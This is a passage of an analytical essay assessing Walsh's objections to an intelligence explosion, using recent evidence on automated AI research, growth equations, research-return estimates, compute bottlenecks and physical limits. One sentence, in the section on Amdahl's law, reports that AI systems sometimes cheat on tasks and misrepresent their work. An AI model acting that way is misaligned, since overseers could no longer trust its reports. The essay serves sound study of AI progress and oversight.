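This is a reasonable question, but the "we" in Chalmers's sentence means people. Chalmers expects human researchers to keep improving an algorithm they designed, which doesn't require the AI to have any talent for research. So the sentence doesn't confuse the two abilities. Walsh's charge applies better to the next step of Chalmers's argument, where each machine designs its successor. That step depends on the proportionality thesis, which ties a machine's intelligence to its skill at designing other machines, and Walsh in effect denies that thesis.

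Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research, so it could improve its successors up to whatever limits physics and theory impose. This follows, but only because the definition already includes that skill. A runaway has to start from a machine that is not yet superintelligent, and Yampolskiy gives no reason to think that such a machine would be good at AI research. He also assumes that there is a way to raise intelligence further. He admits that this is speculation, which is why he rates Walsh's objection so highly.

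A simpler reply is that AI research is itself a task. It consists of reading, having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Walsh is right that skill at recognising speech doesn't bring skill at any of these, but a system might learn them the way it learns anything else. AI systems have learned some parts of this work better than others.

### Tuning settings and searching for designs

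The most modest kind of automatic improvement is choosing a network's settings, such as how large a correction it makes after each mistake. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used a statistical program to choose the settings for an image-recognition network, and its error rate was about three percentage points lower than with an expert's settings. People still supplied the network, the learning algorithm and the list of settings to adjust. Walsh knew about this kind of tuning and argued, in part, that its benefits run out.

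Researchers went further within months of his paper. In June 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one neural network to calculate the corrections by which a second network learns, which until then had been done with hand-written formulas. The trained network beat the standard formulas on the kinds of problem it was trained on and on some similar ones, but it failed when the second network used a different type of artificial neuron. In November Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, had a network propose designs for image-recognition networks. Their system trained and scored 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at once, and used the scores to improve its proposals. The best design got 3.65 percent of the test images wrong, slightly fewer than the best comparable human design.

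In both cases machine learning improved machine learning, which Walsh had seen no reason to expect. But these improvements did not lead to further ones. Zoph and Le's system produced a better image classifier, which cannot be used to design networks. Zoph and Le had also chosen the building blocks their system could combine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a theoretical paper about this kind of feedback, Ord (2026) still counts learned training methods, along with AI-written code and automated experiments, as "minor examples" of AI automating its own development.

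### Discovering algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches among programs instead of combinations of ready-made parts. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores the results. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method people had used since 1969.

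AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23 percent speedup in one of the computations used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had slightly sped up the production of its own successor. Walsh's statement that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves" was no longer true, although a 1 percent gain is far from runaway improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that gives an idea of the pace since then. The company, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours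 to make it 4 times as fast.

In both examples, people chose the goal and the measure of success. A computer could check each attempt, so the system could try a great many changes and keep the ones that worked. Such a search is much harder when each test takes weeks of training, or when nobody has decided what would count as an improvement.

### Choosing experiments

When experiments are expensive, a researcher has to decide which ones are worth running and what to conclude from them. AI researchers call this skill *taste*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it separately from programming skill. Participants only describe experiments in words. The same coding agent writes the code for every participant, runs it and reports the results, and the participant then decides what to try next.

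The eight tasks are meant to resemble work at a leading AI company, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist prompts designed to mislead it. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and their best attempt became the standard for that task.

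The score compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, roughly as if it needed 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37, since models did far better on some tasks than on others. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its score. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

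GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months. But the recent acceleration is only in how quickly models reach a given result. If we ignore computing time and measure only the quality of the final results, the score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear sign of speeding up.

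The transcripts also show where the experts were better. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. More thinking may help with this kind of work. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost about 50% more, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero.

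All eight tasks give the participant a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the scoring rule. With the rule hidden, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the harder versions, so their efficiency might have fallen as much.

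TasteVal also starts from a problem that someone else has chosen. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that choice in *TASTE*, where they asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers would agree with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

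Anthropic reports a more favourable result from its own researchers' work. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had set off in an unproductive direction, and showed models only what had happened up to that point. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, and another Claude model judged the answers, so the improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people.

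### Running the whole research cycle

In September 2026, 22 researchers compiled the evidence on how much of AI research is now automated. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

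Anthropic published the second figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. For each category, one Claude model investigated how much of the work AI did, and another graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

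The company's models therefore graded their own contribution, and outsiders have little to check the result against. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

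AI systems have also completed whole research projects. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times the hours the two people put in.

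This is the most complete example of automated research here. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

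### What the 22 researchers expect

Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They base this partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, they say, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months.

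The date depends heavily on the rate of doubling. In spring 2026, METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings away. Those doublings would take until mid-2027 at the faster rate and until early 2029 at the slower rate. A model that can complete a three-month programming task might still be unable to run a three-month research project in which the goal changes along the way.

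Chan and colleagues then estimate how large an automated workforce could be. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on an attempt of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. To allow for error, they widen this to between 2 million and 200 million, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

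This estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as top researchers at today's running costs, but better models might need much more text to do a day's work. The estimate also leaves out the computing power that millions of researchers would need for their experiments. Chan and colleagues discuss a shortage of computing power as one of several obstacles, along with a lack of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more. They conclude that the productivity gains so far are not enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Whether the gains would then compound or fade depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

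When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into an existing forecasting model, its probability that improving taste alone would be enough to produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on their small, easily scored tasks carries over to research at the largest companies.

### The case against a closed loop

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that AI will improve itself without people, because the work people still do may matter most. Jaffe and Sherburn's data on originality support this view. They used a model to sort 540 submissions by how new their methods were. Some tuned an existing recipe, some combined known methods and some modified a known method, but none contained a newly invented component. They also looked at about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful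 attempts and again found no inventions.

If AI systems can only rearrange what is already known, progress should slow once they have tried the promising combinations. Further progress might then require a new idea, as it did with the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

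The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this evidence. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a recipe, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method and get it to work. Anthropic also argues that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for ordinary progress, but a runaway would have to continue long after researchers had used up the ideas available at the start. The lack of inventions is a better reason to doubt a long runaway than a short burst of progress.

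A second reason for doubt is that more code doesn't mean proportionately more research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

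In a July note on these figures, METR (2026) suggests that AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same job, or that much of the extra is low-value code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic put the overall gain to its research and development from Mythos at "well short of" twofold. The estimates can all be roughly right, because research needs computing power as well as labour, and speeding up researchers doesn't add computing power.

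The tasks that people still do also limit the speed of the whole process, a constraint engineers call Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code faster than people at Anthropic can review it. Anthropic has begun to automate reviewing too, and found that an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But removing people altogether would be risky while AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues report. They add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

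Walsh's description of deep learning was accurate in 2016 but is now out of date. AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and they can do some of it better than experts when somebody has defined the problem and a way to score the answer. His more general claim is weaker too. If skill at tasks had nothing to do with skill at improving AI, models that got better at tasks would have no particular tendency to get better at improving AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the taste scores of the models they tested with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability, and found that the two rise closely together. The link may exist partly because companies train their models on programming and research, and it need not hold for future systems, but it is the kind of link that Chalmers's argument depends on.

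Walsh's distinction still holds. Deep Speech 2 could have become perfect at transcription without contributing anything to AI research, and later systems contribute because they can write programs and reason about experiments. He was also right that people make an essential contribution, although it is much smaller than in 2016. They choose the problems, decide what counts as success and judge which results to trust. No company has yet reported a system that does all of this and builds its own successor.

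## The mathematics of growth: diminishing returns

Walsh's fourth argument is that even if AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, this might not lead to runaway growth in intelligence, because each improvement could be smaller than the one before. He observes that people who expect a singularity usually assume each generation of machines will be better than the last by a roughly constant fraction. Most AI systems so far have instead improved quickly at first, while there was "low hanging fruit", and then very slowly. He thinks this helps explain why many early AI researchers were too optimistic.

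The other half of the argument is that the problems machines must solve to improve further get harder more quickly than the machines get better, even if the machines' improvements don't shrink. Walsh takes this idea from a 2011 article by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, who called it the "complexity brake". They wrote that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated. They expected this to slow progress towards understanding human cognition.

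Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step forward takes twice as much research as the last and makes the machines 1.5 times as productive. Each step then takes a third longer than the one before (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33), so progress slows even as the machines improve. If we swap the two numbers, each step takes a quarter less time. The brake slows progress only if research gets harder faster than the machines get more productive. Walsh offers little evidence that it does, beyond mentioning that some people think theoretical physics is running into such a brake. Allen and Greaves were also writing about understanding the mind, and AI developers have made a lot of progress without that understanding, largely by using more data and bigger networks.

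### Halving gains and the harmonic series

Walsh illustrates the first half with a system whose every gain is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, it reaches 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each gain covers half of the remaining distance to 2, so the system can keep improving forever and get as close to 2 as you like, but it will never pass 2, which is double its starting level.

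The ceiling depends on the first gain, whose size Walsh doesn't state. If the first gain is *g* and each later one is half the last, the gains add up to 2*g*, so the system approaches 1 + 2*g*. A first gain of 1/2 gives Walsh's ceiling of 2, but a first gain of 5 gives 11, and one of 50 gives 101. The ceiling also depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 90 percent of the last, a first gain of 1/2 leads to a ceiling of 6, and at 99 percent the ceiling is 51. Chalmers's version of the same worry, in which gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on compound, ends only about 21 percent above the starting point. So we need some idea of how high the ceiling is, not just that it exists.

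Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a *kernel*, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip. If it already uses the chip at 50 percent efficiency, no programmer, human or artificial, can more than double that efficiency. They add that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. By Amdahl's law, a system that improves only the easy parts would have a "growth spurt" and then stall.

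Yampolskiy replies to Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 and so on, in which the gains also shrink but the total has no upper limit. The terms after the first fall into groups that each add up to at least 1/2: 1/2 by itself, then 1/3 + 1/4, then the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. There is always another group, so the total eventually passes any number.

The harmonic series grows without limit even though its terms shrink, so diminishing returns don't imply a limit. But the series is a poor model for a runaway, because it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one round of improvement a year, a system would need more than 12,000 years to become ten times as intelligent as at the start. Yampolskiy also suggests that a system may find better improvements as it gets better, and concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns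 won't diminish. He gives no reason for treating the two outcomes as equally likely, and in his earlier paper he expected valuable improvements to become rarer and smaller after an early peak.

### How long each round takes

Both series add up gains round by round, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, by the same arithmetic as Walsh's gains. A system with harmonic gains would pass 10, 20 and any higher level before the two years were over. A system with Walsh's halving gains would still stay below 2, though it would get close to 2 much sooner than if every round took a year.

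In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord proves the general rule that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the gains add up to infinity and the rounds take a finite total time. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, the total time is infinite, and no gains, however large, will produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, which is barely shorter, the total time is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/*n* are enough.

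Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could get arbitrarily short. Developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades, and designing a better pre-training process (the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text) takes months. A system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he doubts it could keep finding large improvements there while the model itself stayed the same. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, a constant percentage gain per round produces exponential growth. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while automation was shortening the rounds, then exponential at a much higher rate than before, and finally flat.

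That rules out infinite intelligence, but the singularity as Walsh defines it requires only fast exponential growth. A machine that improved by 10 percent every week would be about 142 times as intelligent after a year. Walsh's argument therefore works only if the percentage gains shrink.

### The growth equation

A common way to combine the size and the speed of improvements is to replace separate rounds with a smooth curve:

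dI/dt = c·I^r

Here *I* is intelligence and dI/dt is its growth rate. The positive constant *c* scales that rate, and the exponent *r*, the returns parameter, determines how strongly current intelligence speeds up further gains. If *r* = 0, intelligence has no effect on the rate and growth is linear. If *r* = 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and if *r* = 2, it improves four times as fast. The table shows how intelligence grows when *c* = 1 and intelligence starts at 1.

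| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the last. When *r* = 1, all doublings take the same time. When *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the last.

If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, which supports Walsh. Intelligence may still rise by more each year than the year before, as it does when *r* = 0.5, but the percentage gains shrink. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, which counts as a singularity by Walsh's definition if it is fast enough. If *r* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, as Chan and colleagues note, *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI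 approaches its computational and physical limits, so the practical question is how far intelligence would rise first.

A low *r* doesn't guarantee slow progress, because *c* matters too. With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 10, intelligence reaches 121 at time 2 instead of 4. The equation also can't represent Walsh's own example. Whatever the value of *r*, the speed stays above zero at every finite level of intelligence, so growth never stops. Using this equation therefore means assuming that there is no ceiling, unless one is added separately.

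### From diminishing returns to a number

Economists estimate *r* with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β represents the complexity brake, measuring how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If *L* stays fixed and β is positive, the growth rate of technology falls as technology improves.

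Automation changes this because *L* no longer stays fixed. If AI does all the research and *A* measures the software's efficiency, doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting for *L* in the equation gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The returns parameter *r* is therefore 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β.

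Many papers report the ratio λ/β instead, and some also call it *r*. Calling it the *research return* avoids confusion. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. The research return is generally a different number from *r*, but it is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They compared spending on research with the progress it produced in fields including agriculture, drug development and computer hardware. In each field, maintaining the same rate of progress had taken more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as an exponent on *A* well below 1 when research effort is held constant.

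This supports Walsh's claim that improvements get harder, but researchers in those fields couldn't multiply themselves by making a discovery such as better wheat. The findings are therefore evidence about β and leave open whether an automated workforce would grow quickly enough to compensate. Bloom and colleagues also measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, so their figures don't show what extra researchers would achieve with the same equipment.

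### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, applied this approach to AI. They concluded that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even without additional hardware. They based this on the historical returns to software research, drawing heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. A follow-up paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also drew heavily on those estimates, so the two papers are not independent evidence that returns are high. Davidson and Houlden had to assume how far software could improve before reaching its limits, and allowed for anything from a millionfold to a ten-quadrillion-fold gain in efficiency.

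Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the research return for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with how quickly software had become more efficient. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the ranges they considered 90 percent likely were very wide: about 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

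Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would then take 76 percent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, about as long as recent doublings in training efficiency, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. They assume that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

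The average of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If we set λ to 1 and keep the research return the same, the tenfold speed-up still happens but takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The number of papers is also a crude measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the research behind these models. They think that counting academic research more fully would probably raise the estimated return. Academic research has grown more slowly than research at the companies, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

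A more serious problem makes the estimates too high. Companies were using much more computing power every year while researchers were improving the software, and some improvements help much only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, gives a far larger advantage in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is the computing power used for training. While *A* and *T* rise together, better software seems to help a great deal. If *T* stops rising, further software improvements add nothing once *A* has caught up with *T*. Data from a period of rapid growth in computing can therefore overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

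Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation still works when research effort grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. It was designed for whole economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. According to the equation, an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality they would still have to wait for their experiments.

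Another assumption is that a better AI system is equivalent to more researchers. If Finney was right that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, this can't always hold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two kinds of progress separately. Gains in efficiency produce more AI research from the same computers, and gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. This is more realistic, but the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

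It is also unclear how much past progress came from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill say that if most of it came from better data, a software-driven explosion would be less likely. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, reports a study of pre-training between 2019 and 2026 in which data explained more of the improvement than network design did. But he says the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without outside expertise, so AI that can automate the rest of their work may be able to do it too.

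### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

A company could create millions of automated researchers far faster than it could build new data centres to run their experiments. If researchers and computing power are *substitutes*, the extra researchers can make up for the shortage, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully, as the best models already do in TasteVal. If they are *complements*, like cooks and ovens, the extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers.

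Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. They estimated that about two-thirds of spending on AI research goes on computing. Under a standard economic formula, research output is then proportional to K^(2/3)·L^(1/3), where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, so eight times as many researchers with the same computers would only double the output. The correction divides the research return by three, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. These are well below the threshold, so Walsh would be right on these figures.

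The correction assumes that companies divide their budgets in the most productive way, so that the share they spend on computing shows how much it contributes. It also assumes that this share would stay the same after automation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead tried to measure the relationship between computing power and labour, fitting two statistical models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two inputs were substitutes in the first model, but complements in the second, which took into account how large the leading AI models had become. Data on four companies over ten years aren't enough to decide between these results.

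The two models differ over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited evidence suggests that an explosion from software alone is impossible. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some support to the view that experiments have to grow, describing research in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and test. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

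Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This helps if the experiments stay the same size, but the shortage remains if companies use the savings to train larger models and useful experiments have to grow in proportion.

Even when inputs are complements, research can speed up greatly before reaching a limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers a formula in which labour (*L*) and computing power (*K*) are moderately strong complements. With equal weights, research output is (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is −0.2. As *L* grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves 2⁵·K, or 32 times the output when *L* and *K* are equal. Unlimited automated research labour would therefore speed up software progress about 30-fold at most.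 Once research effort stopped rising, any complexity brake would slow the growth rate, as it does with a fixed number of human researchers.

Even this ceiling is uncertain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the formula were right, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck by now, but neither has. The reply accepted this as a good objection to the simple formula, but added that it is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, rather than computing power in general.

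### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show

In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Progress has not stalled in the way it would in Walsh's halving example.

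But a rising index isn't enough to determine *r*, because companies have also been putting more into AI every year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows by a factor of 2.7, and they count an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency as worth the same. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add 9 to 10 points a year. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year before AI did much of the research, which would add another 7. The total is more than the 14 points observed, so growing investment could explain the whole trend without any contribution from AI improving itself.

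Walsh's quibble about scales also applies to *r*. Steady growth of 14 points a year on the index is linear, so *r* = 0. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index. On that scale, the same progress is exponential, with *r* = 1, and multiplies capability by about 1.2 million every year. Ord shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm changes the exponent but not whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

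Two years of scores would be too short a record even if everyone agreed on the scale. In the table above, the three curves are all between 1.56 and 1.78 at time 0.5, too close to distinguish reliably using a measure with an error of 10 percent. By time 1.9, one is at 400 and another is below 4.

Cunningham and colleagues use the index more informatively, by asking how much each point adds to research. They multiply the research return, the increase in research effort per point, and the 6.5 points that come from making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. If the product is more than 1, AI progress accelerates without any extra people or computers. They take the research return to be 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. For progress to accelerate, each point then has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

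To see whether it does, Chan and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In February 2025, when the earlier model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated the gain at about fourfold, or 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Chan and colleagues base their view that the gains so far are too small to trigger an intelligence explosion on this calculation.

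The result is sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. That change alone lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observed. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If it was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent.

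The gain per point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues remark that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to them. AI companies could measure the current gain per point by giving similar research teams the same computing power and models that differ by a few points, then comparing what the teams achieve.

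## Physics and complexity theory: limits no machine can pass

Even the fastest growth stops at a limit, so it matters how far that limit is above human intelligence. In his last two arguments, Walsh looks for such a limit, first in physics and complex systems, then in problems too hard for any computer.

### How much room physics leaves

Walsh points out that any thinking machine has to obey the laws of physics. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can know exactly both the position and the momentum of a particle, or when a radioactive atom will decay. He accepts that an electronic or quantum machine would probably have much higher limits than a brain, and that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum. But he also sees no reason to think that the maximum must be far above us.

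He gives no figures, but we can work some out. Signals travel along fast nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could pass signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. The speed of light matters more to a very fast machine. If a chip takes three billion steps a second, light can travel only 10 centimetres per step, so parts that work closely together can't be far apart.

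Quantum uncertainty limits what a machine can predict more than how well it can think. Even the most intelligent machine imaginable couldn't predict when a particular atom will decay, but very few tasks depend on knowing this.

Energy is a more serious constraint. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase about 7×10²¹ bits a second. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more in either direction. If the estimate is right, the brain uses enough energy for nearly seven million erasures per operation. Even if an operation needs a thousand erasures, an ideal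 machine could do thousands of times as much computing as a brain on the same power.

Today's chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. But a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer could avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, although ordinary computers don't work this way.

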